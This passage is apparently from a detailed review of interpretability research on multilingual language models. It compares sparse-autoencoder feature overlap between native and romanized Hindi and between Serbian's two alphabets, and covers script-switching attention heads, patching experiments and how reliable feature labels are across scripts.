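If a model can't read romanized Hindi, it is no surprise that different features fire. To rule this out, Verma and colleagues had the models translate native and romanized sentences into English, after showing them eight examples. They scored the translations with BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare a translation with a reference, and higher scores are better. These are the scores for the two larger models:

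| Language | Llama 3 8B, native | Llama 3 8B, romanized | Gemma 2 9B, native | Gemma 2 9B, romanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Bulgarian | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Hindi | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Bengali | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Marathi | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Chinese | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Urdu | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
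| Korean | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| Japanese | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.19 |

Verma and colleagues conclude that the low overlap can't be due to a lack of training, because the larger models have substantial competence in romanized text. The table supports this for Russian and Bulgarian, and partly for Hindi. For the other six languages, the scores fall by more than half, so poor comprehension remains a plausible reason for the low overlap.

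Part of the problem may be the romanization itself. Everyday Hindi and Urdu are close enough for their speakers to understand each other, yet in Gemma 2 9B romanized Hindi scores 0.53 and romanized Urdu 0.32. Urdu's script usually omits short vowels, so converting it letter by letter produces words with vowels missing. Romanized Chinese without diacritics doesn't mark tones, which distinguish many words. ICU's general conversion to Latin letters gives the Chinese characters in Japanese text their Mandarin pronunciation, so if the researchers used it, their romanized Japanese was partly Mandarin.

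Ebing and colleagues, whose small romanized models are described in the previous section, also say that romanization can do harm by losing information from the script. The second harm they name is that romanized languages share more word pieces and may interfere with each other. Converting Serbian from Cyrillic to Latin, however, loses almost no information.

Russian therefore gives Verma and colleagues their strongest evidence. Gemma 2 9B translates it almost as well in Latin letters as in Cyrillic, yet the researchers report that the feature lists still differ. But the eight examples may have helped the model recognize romanized Russian, and the feature experiments had no such examples. A model that can translate romanized Russian after seeing examples might still represent an isolated romanized sentence poorly.

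### Features for subjects never enter the comparison

Requiring a feature to fire in 98% of a language's examples rules out almost all features for particular subjects. FLORES+ covers travel, science, politics and much else, so a feature for snow would fire in only a small share of its sentences, and even a feature for politics in general would fall short of 98%. Subject features like these make up much of what Karne compared.

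Both results could therefore be true of the same model. Suppose a Hindi sentence activates 200 features, of which ten are general markers of Hindi text. After romanization, two of the markers and 170 of the other features remain active, and a new feature of the same kind replaces each one lost. The overlap is 2/18, or 0.11, for the markers and 172/228, or 0.75, for all active features. These invented figures give overlaps close to those in both studies.

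There is good evidence that many features which look like language detectors depend on how the language is written. But Verma and colleagues go too far when they conclude that models process scripts through "disjoint subspaces". Their lists include only a tiny fraction of the features, chosen for being typical of particular languages. When Cohere Labs classified every feature in a dictionary for Tiny Aya, only about 6% fired mainly in one script.

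This explanation follows directly from how SAE-LAPE works and is probably the most important one, but it may not be sufficient. In Karne's March study, unrelated Serbian sentences in different alphabets shared more features than unrelated Serbian and English sentences did. Some features therefore seem to mark Serbian in both alphabets, and SAE-LAPE is meant to find such features. If it found many of them, the overlap would be higher for Serbian than for romanized Hindi, and the choice of features couldn't explain that difference.

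### Small changes can remove a feature from the list

Verma and colleagues selected features separately for each version of the text. A feature that fires on 12% of native Hindi tokens and 9% of romanized ones would appear only on the native list, even though it responds to both.

Tokenization alone can cause such a change. Suppose a feature fires on one token in every four words. If each word takes two tokens, the feature fires on 12.5% of tokens, which is above the 10% cutoff. If another spelling takes three tokens per word, the rate falls to 8.3%, below the cutoff. This can happen in any layer, which is another reason low overlap in deep layers doesn't rule out an effect of tokenization.

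Romanizing all the languages at once also changes what each language is compared with. A feature for romanized Indian languages might fire equally often in Hindi, Marathi, Bengali and Urdu. Some of the comparisons would then exclude it, because they include only features shared by at most three languages.

The type of SAE can have a similar effect. The Llama SAEs use TopK and keep only 32 features per token, so stronger features can crowd out others. The researchers set a similar limit of 200 features per token for Gemma's JumpReLU SAEs, while Karne's method has no such limit.

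Overlap scores are less stable when the feature lists are short. If two lists have four features each and share two, the overlap is 0.33, and one more match would raise it to 0.60. Verma and colleagues found so few SAE features for some languages in Gemma that they called part of the shuffling comparison unstable and included features shared by up to five languages instead of three. *LangFIR* (2026) instead removes features that also fire on random tokens, which typically leaves fewer than five features per language in Llama 3.1 8B.

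The shuffling experiment suggests that these cutoffs don't explain all of the low overlap, because it used the same cutoffs and gave much higher overlaps. But shuffling barely changed the firing rates, so few features would have crossed a cutoff. Romanization changed the rates noticeably, even for features that stayed on both lists.

Researchers could test whether the features depend on script by selecting them on Hindi in Devanagari, then measuring how often the same features fire on romanized Hindi. If most rates fell to nearly zero, the features would depend on script. If many fell only slightly, for example from 12% to 9%, the cutoffs would be exaggerating the difference.

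### Unfamiliar spelling

Karne's explanation is that romanized text is rare in models' training data. If this is right, much of what Verma and colleagues measured is a response to unfamiliar spelling.

This needs qualifying for Hindi, because people often write it in romanized form. *The Invisible Gap* (2026) cites a collection of patients' WhatsApp messages in which 83% of the Hindi messages and 73% of the Telugu ones were romanized. But people's spellings differ from ICU's. The paper gives the example *aap kaise hain* ("how are you?"), while letter-by-letter conversion produces something like *āpa kaisē haiṁ*, or *apa kaise haim* without the diacritics. A model's training data may contain a great deal of the first spelling and very little of the other two.

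Removing diacritics changes the spelling but not the script, so its effect fits Karne's explanation. The Russian translation scores count against a simple version of that explanation, in which the model can't understand the text. However, a model could understand romanized Russian and still have features that respond to its unusual appearance. Unfamiliar spelling is therefore a plausible partial cause, though no one has directly measured its effect on the features.

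Everyday romanization would be the better test for practical purposes. Andrylie and colleagues identify a text's language by counting how often the features that SAE-LAPE selects for each language fire, and they report results comparable to fastText, a standard language classifier. If the Hindi features come from Devanagari text and depend on the script, such a detector would probably miss much of the Hindi that people type. Verma and colleagues used Dakshina, a dataset with context-aware romanizations of South Asian languages, but only for supplementary analysis, because its sentences aren't aligned across languages. SAE-LAPE needs only text in each language, so the lack of alignment shouldn't prevent a fuller test.

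### What the SAEs read, and where

The SAEs in the romanization study read each layer's MLP output, while Karne's read the residual stream. If layer 8 adds to the residual stream that a sentence is about snow, an SAE on the residual stream can still find this at layer 20, but an SAE on layer 20's MLP output receives only what that MLP adds. The residual stream might therefore show more of the meaning that the two scripts share, while the output of an MLP that mostly prepares the next token might show more of the script.

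This is an inference from the structure of the models, and neither study tests it. The SAEs Google DeepMind released for Gemma 2 include both kinds, so researchers could compare them on the same model and sentences.

The studies also differ in the tokens they examine. SAE-LAPE counts firing on every token. Karne looked only at the last token, usually a full stop, which may have raised the Serbian overlap. This difference could explain part of the conflict even if romanized Hindi and Serbian behave identically.

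Model size matters less. Karne's main result comes from a model with 27 billion parameters, three times as many as the largest that Verma and colleagues used. But in Karne's March study, the overlap between the Serbian alphabets was well above baseline even in the 1-billion-parameter model. The closest comparison is between two Llama models of the same size. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.48 for Serbian, and Llama 3 8B scored 0.25 for romanized text. That gap is narrower than the one between the headline figures, but the two scores still measure different things.

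### The experiment that would decide

Each study combined one kind of text with one way of counting features. The other two combinations are missing:

| | All active features | Features selected by SAE-LAPE |
|---|---|---|
| Serbian in its two alphabets | High overlap (Karne) | Not tested |
| Hindi in Devanagari and romanized | Not tested | Low overlap (Verma and colleagues) |

If the choice of features explains the conflict, Serbian should show low overlap with SAE-LAPE, and romanized Hindi should show high overlap when all active features are counted. If unfamiliar spelling explains it, Serbian should show high overlap and romanized Hindi low overlap under both methods. A mixture of the two causes would give results in between.

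The experiment would have to use the same model, SAEs and token positions in all four cells. Each cell also needs its own reference points. When comparing all active features, these are unrelated sentences, as in Karne's studies. For SAE-LAPE, researchers could split the native text into halves and select features from each, which would show how much the lists vary between samples of the same kind of text. The other languages should stay in their usual scripts so that only the text under test changes.

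Adding rows for romanized Russian and for Hindi romanized the way people type it would make the results easier to interpret. Russian and its romanization use the same two alphabets as Serbian, but the Latin spelling is unusual for Russian readers and probably for models too. Comparing Russian with Serbian would therefore show the effect of unfamiliar spelling more clearly than Hindi can. The new Hindi row would show whether a familiar romanization activates more of the features for Devanagari text than ICU's version does.

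As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published this experiment. Karne tested only Serbian, Russian and English in their normal spelling. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, cites the findings of Verma and colleagues as a reason to use transliteration controls and texts with matched content. It also warns that a feature's preference for a language doesn't show whether the feature preserves a particular linguistic distinction across languages. Filling in the missing cells would require little new material, since FLORES+ contains both Hindi and Serbian, and both research groups have released their code.

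## Do shared and script-bound features do different work in the model?

Shared and script-bound features probably do different work, but nobody seems to have tested this on SAE features with script as the only difference. Experiments that change whole activation vectors or attention heads show that the meaning of a common word carries over between scripts, and that a few late components can determine which script the model writes in. Experiments that change SAE features compare languages, and their results are less clear.

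Measuring overlap can't show whether shared and script-bound features function differently, so researchers change activations while the model runs. They may use steering, set a unit to zero or to an average value (ablation), or copy activations from a run on one text into a run on another (activation patching).

### Latin letters on the way to other scripts

Models sometimes seem to produce a word internally in Latin letters before writing it in another script. *RomanLens* (Saji, Husain and colleagues, 2025) found this with the logit lens. A language model normally converts only its last layer's vector into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens does the same with earlier layers, to show which token the model would predict if it stopped there. When Llama 2 7B translated the French word *porte* ("door") into Hindi, pieces of the romanized form *darwaza* appeared on and off in layers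 20 to 29, before the Devanagari pieces.

The researchers then measured how often this happens in the last ten layers of Gemma 2 9B, using over 100 words per language. They counted a step if a piece of the romanized word had a probability above 0.1. Such pieces appeared for Hindi, Gujarati, Tamil, Telugu, Malayalam and Georgian, but not for Chinese. For most languages, these pieces appeared in no more than about 1% of cases for a word's first token and 20% for its last.

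Those rates are too low to show that every word passes through a Latin form, although the cutoff misses weaker signals. The logit lens also can't show that the model uses the Latin tokens. Latin and Devanagari tokens for the same sound may have similar output vectors, in which case an intermediate prediction would resemble both.

A patching experiment by Saji and colleagues provides stronger evidence. For example, one prompt might ask Gemma to translate the Hindi word for "elephant" into Italian, and another might ask it to translate the Malayalam word for "sun". The researchers copied the vectors at the last token of the Hindi word, from a chosen layer upwards, into the second prompt. If these vectors encode the concept, the model should write the Italian word for "elephant". They compared the results for Hindi words in Devanagari and in romanized form.

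The script made almost no difference. The KL divergence between the two sets of results, which would be zero if they were identical, stayed below 0.01. The same was true when the researchers averaged vectors from several source languages.

For these words, then, a vector from romanized text has the same effect as one from Devanagari. But the test used common single words, and each prompt included five worked examples. The same family of models translated whole sentences much worse from romanized Hindi than from Devanagari. The experiment also moved entire vectors, so it doesn't show which features carried the concept.

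### A few attention heads can switch the script

In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that determine which script it writes in. They used four chat models from the Llama 3.1 and Aya Expanse families, with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Most of their texts were Hindi and Arabic, each in its usual script and in Latin letters.

They started with steering. At each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, they averaged the activations for 900 romanized sentences and for the same sentences in native script, and computed the direction from one average to the other:

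$$v = \frac{\bar{h}_{lat} - \bar{h}_{nat}}{\lVert \bar{h}_{lat} - \bar{h}_{nat} \rVert}.$$

Adding a small multiple of $v$ at every layer usually made the model answer Devanagari prompts in romanized Hindi, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. In one example, the romanized answer still gave sensible advice on time management. A direction built from Hindi and Arabic alone also usually turned Cyrillic, Greek and Thai output into Latin letters. The reverse direction had no single target script, and sometimes Polish drifted towards Cyrillic and Indonesian towards Thai.

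The researchers then turned to attention heads, the units within each layer that separately copy information from earlier positions. They ran 50 sentences in both scripts and copied the output of one head at a time from one run to the other. For each head, they measured the change in

$$m = \log \sum_{t \in V_{nat}} e^{z_t} - \log \sum_{t \in V_{lat}} e^{z_t},$$

where $z_t$ is the model's score for token $t$, and $V_{nat}$ and $V_{lat}$ are the tokens that begin with a native-script or a Latin character. The value $m$ is the log-odds that the next token will be in native script and not in Latin. When the researchers copied from native-script runs into Latin ones, a few heads in layers 20 to 30 (of 32) had large effects. In the other direction, no head stood out.

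On 70 new prompts, patching the five strongest heads at every step switched the output from Latin to Devanagari every time, while patching them only at the first token switched it 36% of the time. From Devanagari to Latin, the rates were 77% and 4%. Patching five random heads never switched the script. Heads found using Hindi or Arabic also worked for most of five other languages, including Russian and Japanese.

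These heads are enough to switch the script, but the model often still answers in native script without them. When Gurgurov and colleagues set the ten strongest heads to zero, 80% of the answers to native-script prompts stayed in native script. The other 20% changed to Latin letters, which the researchers take as a sign that Latin is the model's default.

The researchers also argue that non-Latin output depends on a compact mechanism, while Latin output comes from many small contributions. The measurements of single heads support this. The difference between 100% and 77% is weaker support, because the researchers ranked heads by the sum of each head's effects in both directions. The effects towards native script were much larger, so the ranking mostly selected heads that promote native script, which would be worse at switching the output to Latin.

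Late heads that handle script are consistent with the drop in overlap between the Serbian alphabets near the output. But the researchers didn't use SAEs, so it is unknown whether these heads write to the features that differ between the alphabets.

### Language first, then content

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, separated a model's choice of language from its choice of content and also intervened on SAE features. Their main model was the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B. They chose sentences that it translated well in one direction, such as Hindi to English, but badly in another, such as Kashmiri to Chinese. They copied the vector at the last token of the prompt from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time.

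For comparison, they also copied the vector from a different sentence or used an average over many good runs. If those work just as well, the vector can't be supplying the content of the sentence.

The switch to English came between layers 15 and 16. Copying the vector from the same sentence raised the output's similarity to the correct English translation by 8.0 points at layer 15 and 28.5 points at layer 16, measured by chrF++, which scores matching characters and words from 0 to 100. A vector from a different sentence gave nearly the same gains, 7.8 and 28.5 points. Content began to transfer at layer 17. On a reading test with four possible answers, copying the matching vector gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. With a vector from another question, accuracy stayed near chance at 26%.

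Switches to a specific non-English language mostly came later, in layers 22 to 24. Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same three stages at different depths, though the stages were less distinct in Llama.

Some results suggest that script has an effect. Patching switched the output from Khmer to Chinese in up to 44% of cases and from Khmer to Hindi in 42%, but from Ukrainian to Russian in only 8%. Languages with different scripts may be easier to switch between, or it may matter more that Ukrainian and Russian are closely related. Testing Serbian in both of its alphabets would distinguish between these explanations. The default to English could likewise reflect either the language or its Latin script.

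### Features that mark a language without controlling it

Qian and Scherrer then tried to produce the switch to English with SAE features. They identified features associated with each language, then switched off those for the original language, added those for English, or did both. With these interventions, 0% to 5% of the outputs were in English, the same range as with no intervention. Using up to 100 features or quadrupling the strength didn't help. By contrast, copying the whole vector, or adding the average difference between good and bad runs, put 76% to 97% of the outputs into English.

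Part of the reason is that the SAE represents this direction poorly at layers 15 and 16, where the switch occurs. A combination of the 50 most relevant features captured only about half of the difference between the average good and bad vectors at those layers, compared with 80% at layer 13. The SAE's reconstruction error was also 4% to 10% of the vector's length, and changing the features can't alter the part of the vector that the SAE leaves out.

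Closely related languages gave the opposite result. At layers 24 and 25, 50 features captured 91% to 95% of the difference between pairs such as Ukrainian and Russian, yet changing them didn't switch the language. Qian and Scherrer conclude that a language signal can have clear features without those features controlling the output at that position. Their conclusion may be right, but this evidence for it is weak because copying the entire vector switched only 6% to 7% of the outputs, compared with 0% to 3% without intervention. There was almost no effect for the features to reproduce.

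One intervention on features did work. The researchers split the features of each good run into those active in at least 90% of the sentences and those specific to particular sentences. When they removed the sentence-specific features from the copied vector at layer 16, the output improved by 4.6 chrF++ points and still switched to English. Removing them made the output 3.6 points worse at layer 17 and 18.5 points worse at layer 28. Removing the same amount from randomly chosen features did more damage, so the loss of signal alone doesn't explain the pattern.

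This is relevant to the conflict between the Serbian and romanized Hindi results. SAE-LAPE selects features like the common ones here, but in Gemma the sentence-specific features carry the content from layer 17 onwards. So the features that SAE-LAPE leaves out have a different function from the ones it selects. However, a feature that fires on most sentences isn't necessarily script-bound, and Qian and Scherrer didn't test whether the common features are.

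### Replacing neurons in Hindi

Verma and colleagues, who found low overlap for romanized text in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, also intervened on the model's own neurons rather than on SAE features. They compared neurons selected for both the native and romanized text of a language with neurons selected only for the native text.

The researchers first used probes, simple statistical models that predict a property from an activation. Each probe predicted a language's family, syntax or sound system from one neuron's average activation in that language. The neurons selected for both scripts gave the best predictions. Each language is only one data point, so the probes had little data, and the researchers used each neuron's best score within each group of properties. This probably inflates all the scores, so the ranking is more reliable than the values.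 The researchers also point out that successful prediction doesn't show that the model uses the information.

For the interventions, they replaced the activations of these neurons on Hindi text with their averages on English text, and vice versa. They measured the effect by perplexity,

$$PPL = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right),$$

which is lower when the model finds the tokens more predictable. These are the ratios of perplexity after the intervention to perplexity before it:

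| Language | Neurons replaced | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Selected for both | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| English | Selected for native only | 1.50 | 0.82 |
| Hindi | Selected for both | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| Hindi | Selected for native only | 0.31 | 7.74 |

Replacing equal numbers of random neurons gave ratios between 0.95 and 1.00.

The small model's perplexity ratio of 0.31 reflects a switch to English, not an improvement in Hindi. When Verma and colleagues read the text the model generated without its Hindi neurons, they found that many continuations had switched from Hindi to fluent English. Perplexity fell because English is easier for the model to predict.

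This explanation works only if perplexity was measured on text the model generated. On a fixed Hindi sentence, a model that assigned more probability to English would assign less to every Hindi token, so its perplexity would rise. The larger model's ratio of 7.74 fits this case. The same kind of intervention moved perplexity in opposite directions in the two models, so the ratio does not reliably show what the intervention did.

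The absolute perplexities are also odd. The reported changes for English imply that the small model had a perplexity of about 2,400 before any intervention, equivalent to choosing among 2,400 equally likely tokens. A working model should do far better on ordinary English sentences, so the switch to English in the generated text is better evidence than the ratios.

The small effect of the neurons selected for both scripts is ambiguous too. These neurons may do the same job in Hindi and English, so that one language's average can replace the other's, or they may do very little. Setting them to zero would distinguish these possibilities.

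The researchers used zeroing only in another experiment, on neurons selected for both normal and word-shuffled text. Zeroing the neurons selected for Hindi raised perplexity to 2.8 times its original value in the 1-billion-parameter model and 4.3 times in the 8-billion one. The smaller model also began to mix scripts within words, writing किरायedarों instead of किरायेदारों ("tenants"), with Latin letters for the sounds in the middle. It produced the right word with part of it in the wrong script, which is the kind of separation one would look for in SAE features.

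Replacing Hindi activations with English ones changes both the language and the script. Using averages from romanized Hindi instead would change the script but keep the language, and the researchers already had the romanized texts.

### Swapping features that languages share

In two 2025 studies, removing shared SAE features had different effects from removing language-specific ones. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts Across Typologically Diverse Languages*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues removed features that represent concepts such as number and tense in many languages. Classifiers for those concepts then performed near chance across languages. In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Deng, Wan and colleagues removed features specific to one language, which mainly impaired the model in that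 language. Neither result isolates the effect of script, because languages also differ in vocabulary and grammar.

Removing a shared feature shows whether it matters, but not whether its activation means the same thing in both languages. If the meaning is the same, replacing the feature's value in one language with its value in the other should change little. In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Bogdanov and Huang (2026) tested this on five models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. They gave the models school maths problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, and kept only those that a model solved correctly in all six languages.

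For each pair of languages, the researchers compared positions at the same distance from the end of the two solutions. They replaced the values of the features active in both with those from the other solution, changing only one of the two, and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed at the end of the reasoning.

They did this with two SAEs per layer. One was an ordinary TopK SAE with up to 128 active features. The other, the geometry-invariant SAE, had an additional loss that rewards similar features for the same problem:

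$$L_{contr} = -\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B} \log \frac{\sum_{j \in P_i} e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{s_{ik}}}.$$

Here $B$ is a batch of activations, $s_{ij}$ measures the similarity between the features of activations $i$ and $j$, and $P_i$ contains the other activations from the same problem as $i$. The loss falls when activations from one problem have more similar features than activations from different problems. $P_i$ can include activations from the same language as $i$, so the SAE can also lower the loss by matching two positions in the same solution.

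The results depended on how many active features the languages shared in the ordinary SAE. In the table, a lower KL divergence means swapping changed the predictions less. The last column compares disruption per swapped feature between the two SAEs.

| Shared in ordinary SAE | Layers tested | Average share, ordinary → new SAE | KL divergence, ordinary → new SAE | Layers where new SAE did better |
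|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 37 | 12% → 24% | 0.20 → 0.30 | 49% |
| 15–60% | 24 | 42% → 60% | 0.43 → 0.25 | 83% |
| Over 60% | 17 | 89% → 89% | 1.58 → 3.52 | 6% |

A training method can make features geometrically more similar across languages without making them more interchangeable. The extra loss raised similarity at nearly every layer, but it reliably made features more interchangeable only in the middle group, mostly layers from two Qwen models. In Llama 3.2 3B, similarity rose more than in any other model, yet the new SAE did better at only 7 of 17 layers.

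The gap is clearest in Gemma 3 4B, where languages shared 87% to 96% of their active features in the ordinary SAE. Sharing 90% corresponds to a Jaccard overlap of 0.82, higher than Karne's 0.73 for Serbian. Yet swapping the values of the shared features changed the model's most likely next token in 18% to 63% of cases, depending on the layer.

It's doubtful, though, that Gemma's features were shared because the problems were the same. Values from a different problem were slightly less disruptive than values from the same problem at the one Gemma layer where Bogdanov and Huang tried them. They explain that Gemma shares about 90% of its features whatever the problem.

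This may be due to how they scaled the activations. They trained the SAEs on standardized activations but used unscaled ones for the main swapping test. A large component present in every unscaled activation could switch on the same features for almost any text. When they repeated the test with standardized activations, the result stayed the same at the two Qwen layers and reversed at three of the other four layers, while the Gemma layer produced no valid swaps. The Qwen result is therefore more reliable than the Gemma one.

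The comparison also lacks a useful baseline for ordinary variation. Bogdanov and Huang compared swaps between languages with swaps within one language, but the within-language swaps copied a solution's values into the same solution, which changes nothing. Swapping values between two different solutions in the same language would have shown how much disruption comes from wording alone, but they sampled only one solution per problem and language.

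The shared features weren't necessarily about mathematics either. Many of the most consistently shared ones fired on the full stop or colon around the final answer, and others fired on the verb that introduces it, such as "is" or German *ist*. These features detect a point in the solution across languages, which is useful to the model, but they raise the same complication as reading Serbian features at the end of a sentence.

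The averages also don't separate the effect of script from that of language. Six of the 15 language pairs use the Latin alphabet for both languages, and the other nine combine languages with different scripts. Reporting the two groups separately would be a simple first check, though the groups would still differ in language as well as script.

### Testing script without changing the language

The interventions that kept the language constant were on romanized words, steering directions and attention heads, and none involved SAE features. Karne's Serbian sentences could be used to test the features directly, with the same design as the swaps between languages.

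A researcher would run the same sentence in Latin and Cyrillic script and replace the values of the shared features in the Cyrillic version with those from the Latin one. If the shared features have the same effect in both alphabets, the model's predictions should hardly change. The same swap between two paraphrases in one alphabet would provide the missing baseline. The researcher would then switch off the features active only in Cyrillic and let the model continue the Cyrillic text. If it continued with the same content in Latin letters, those features would be controlling the script. If the content changed but the alphabet didn't, they would be representing meaning, even though they are active in only one alphabet.

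A third possible result is no change, which is harder to interpret. The features may have no influence, or another part of the model may compensate, as seems to happen when researchers zero the script heads. The SAE may also fail to capture the relevant signal, as with Gemma's switch to English. Copying the whole vector at the same position would help separate these cases. If copying the vector changes the script but changing the features doesn't, the vector carries the signal and the selected features don't capture it. If neither has any effect, the researcher has probably chosen the wrong layer or token.

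## Does a feature's label still hold in another script?

A feature's label often doesn't hold in another script. In the June study, Karne tested features of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 with labels such as "diseases and conditions" that fired on a sentence in both English and Russian. These features failed to fire on the Serbian version in 21% to 30% of cases, depending on the layer. In the deepest layer tested, they failed to fire on Serbian Cyrillic about a third more often than on Serbian Latin.

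The high overlap between the two Serbian alphabets doesn't rule this out, because it reveals little about any single feature.

### How a feature gets its label

Reading examples for thousands of features would take people too long, so researchers have a language model write the labels. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) describes the standard procedure. Researchers run a large collection of text through the model, record where each feature fires, and give the labeler some of the passages where it fires. To check the label, another language model uses it to predict where the feature will fire in new text. The usual score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations (*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026).

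*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) includes a typical labeling prompt, written for crosscoders, which are close relatives of SAEs. GPT-4o receives the 10 tokens on which a feature fires most strongly and 15 on which it doesn't fire, each with five tokens of context on either side. It must describe the main pattern in under 20 words, without listing alternatives. This leaves little room for an exception such as "but rarely in Serbian Cyrillic", even if GPT-4o detected one.

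These labels can be too broad even in English. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives the example of a feature that Neuronpedia says is about web development instructions. Texts written to match that description never activated the feature, because it responds to the programming language Dart. Similarly, when Tian and colleagues asked a language model to write texts that would activate a feature, adding the feature's label to the prompt made the texts less likely to activate it.

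### Why English examples can hide a failure

Serbian makes up about 0.2% of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, according to figures that Karne cites. Suppose a labeler's examples come from similar text and a feature fires equally strongly in every language. Ten random examples would then include no Serbian about 98% of the time ($0.998^{10} \approx 0.98$), compared with 100% if the feature never fired on Serbian. The labeler would see practically the same examples in both cases, so it couldn't tell whether the feature fires on Serbian.

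The 15 examples on which a feature doesn't fire don't help either, because they rarely include Serbian and would even more rarely include a Serbian sentence on the feature's subject. If Serbian is 0.2% of a text collection, missing all of it also barely lowers the feature's score on the usual measure.

Example collections are fairly small. Neuronpedia's page for one Llama feature lists 24,576 passages of 128 tokens from SlimPajama, a mostly English collection. If 0.2% of them were Serbian, there would be about 50 Serbian passages across all subjects. The examples for the Gemma features that Karne tested may come from a different collection.

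Choosing the strongest examples probably narrows the range of languages further. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) measured how evenly features fire across languages, using another relative of the SAE. The spread was consistently narrower in the 100 sentences that activated a feature most strongly than in 4 million tokens of training text, although the difference was largest in the earliest layers, where many features respond to single tokens. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues similarly argue in *Beyond Top Activations* that existing evaluations of labels are unreliable because they typically use only the inputs with the highest activations.

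### Testing the labels on Serbian

Karne used the 300 sentences from the overlap experiment and the four layers that had labels on Neuronpedia (16, 31, 40 and 53 of 62). A feature qualified for a sentence if it fired at the last token of both the English original and the Russian paraphrase. The two texts differ in language, alphabet and wording, so a feature that fires on both probably responds to their content, or to the full stop at the end.

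Karne then downloaded the features' labels, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written, and had another Claude model sort them into categories. Karne kept only the features whose labels described a subject or meaning. At layer 16, this step removed 150 of 437 features but 78% of the feature–sentence pairs, because the removed features fired on about 25 sentences each and the remaining ones on about four. Many of the removed features may have responded to sentence endings.

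For each remaining pair, Karne checked whether the feature also fired on the English paraphrase, the Russian original and the two Serbian versions. The miss rate is the share of pairs in which it did not:

| Layer | Pairs | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic | Serbian average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,072 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 21.0% |
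| 31 | 2,236 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 21.5% |
| 40 | 2,143 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 24.1% |
| 53 | 1,392 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 30.1% |

The same features did not fire on 77% to 96% of unrelated sentences, depending on the layer and language. They are therefore fairly selective, and they still fire far more often on Serbian text about the right subject than on other Serbian text.

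These baselines also affect how to read the trend across layers. At layer 16, the features fired on about 22% of unrelated Serbian sentences, compared with about 4% at layer 53. A feature that fires on almost anything rarely misses, so broad features lower the miss rates at layer 16. A rough correction is to divide each miss rate by the miss rate on unrelated sentences of the same kind. This assumes that features that fire on unrelated text would fire on everything.

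With this correction, the miss rate for Serbian in Latin script is 27% at both layer 16 and layer 53. Between those layers, the Cyrillic rate rises from 27% to 36% and the English rate falls from 19% to 8%. These numbers are rough because the layer 16 baselines are imprecise (the 95% intervals for Serbian run from about 66% to 93%). But they suggest that the miss rate grows with depth mainly for Cyrillic text, not for Serbian in general.

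### Is it really four times as often?

Karne states in the abstract that features miss Serbian up to four times more often than English. This is correct for layer 53, where the miss rate is 30.1% for Serbian and 7.3% for English, a factor of 4.1. The factor is 1.4 at layer 16, 2.3 at layer 31 and 2.6 at layer 40. The miss rate for Serbian is about twice that for Russian at layer 53, and between 1.3 and 1.6 times as high at the other layers.

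The factor also depends on the labeler and the model. It is 3.3 at layer 53 with labels from Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Neuronpedia's default labeler. In the smaller Gemma models, it reached 3.3 with 12 billion parameters and 9 with 1 billion. The 1-billion-parameter model's features missed 53.8% of the Serbian paraphrases and 5.9% of the English ones. That model probably handles Serbian poorly in general, so its result is weak evidence about labels.

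A bigger problem is that the English miss rate is artificially low. Karne chose features using two texts: the English original, on which a feature had to fire, and the Russian paraphrase. The English paraphrase is close to both, because it rewords the English original and the Russian paraphrase was translated from it. The Russian original has a smaller advantage because it shares a language with the Russian paraphrase, while the Serbian versions share a language with neither selection text.

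Karne calls the selection conservative because it excludes features that respond only to English. This is reasonable for the Serbian miss rates, which would probably be higher in a random sample of features. But the selection also makes the gap with English look larger.

Swapping the languages' roles would show how much of the gap comes from feature selection. A researcher could choose features that fire in English and Serbian, then test them on Russian. If these features failed to fire on Russian nearly as often as Karne's failed to fire on Serbian, much of the gap would come from the selection. Karne's released data contains the sentences needed for this test.

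### The Cyrillic disadvantage

The comparison between the two Serbian alphabets avoids this problem. Neither version took part in the selection, and the selection texts included one in each alphabet. The ratio of Cyrillic misses to Latin misses was as follows, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Layer | Claude labels | Gemini labels |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.02 (0.91–1.12) | 1.03 (0.94–1.11) |
| 31 | 1.11 (1.01–1.19) | 1.10 (1.03–1.18) |
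| 40 | 1.17 (1.09–1.26) | 1.21 (1.13–1.29) |
| 53 | 1.35 (1.23–1.49) | 1.36 (1.25–1.47) |

At layer 16, there is no detectable difference between the alphabets. At layer 53, features missed about 482 of the 1,392 Cyrillic cases and 357 of the same cases in Latin letters. Karne calculated the intervals by resampling whole features, which is appropriate because one feature can appear with several sentences, so those cases aren't independent.

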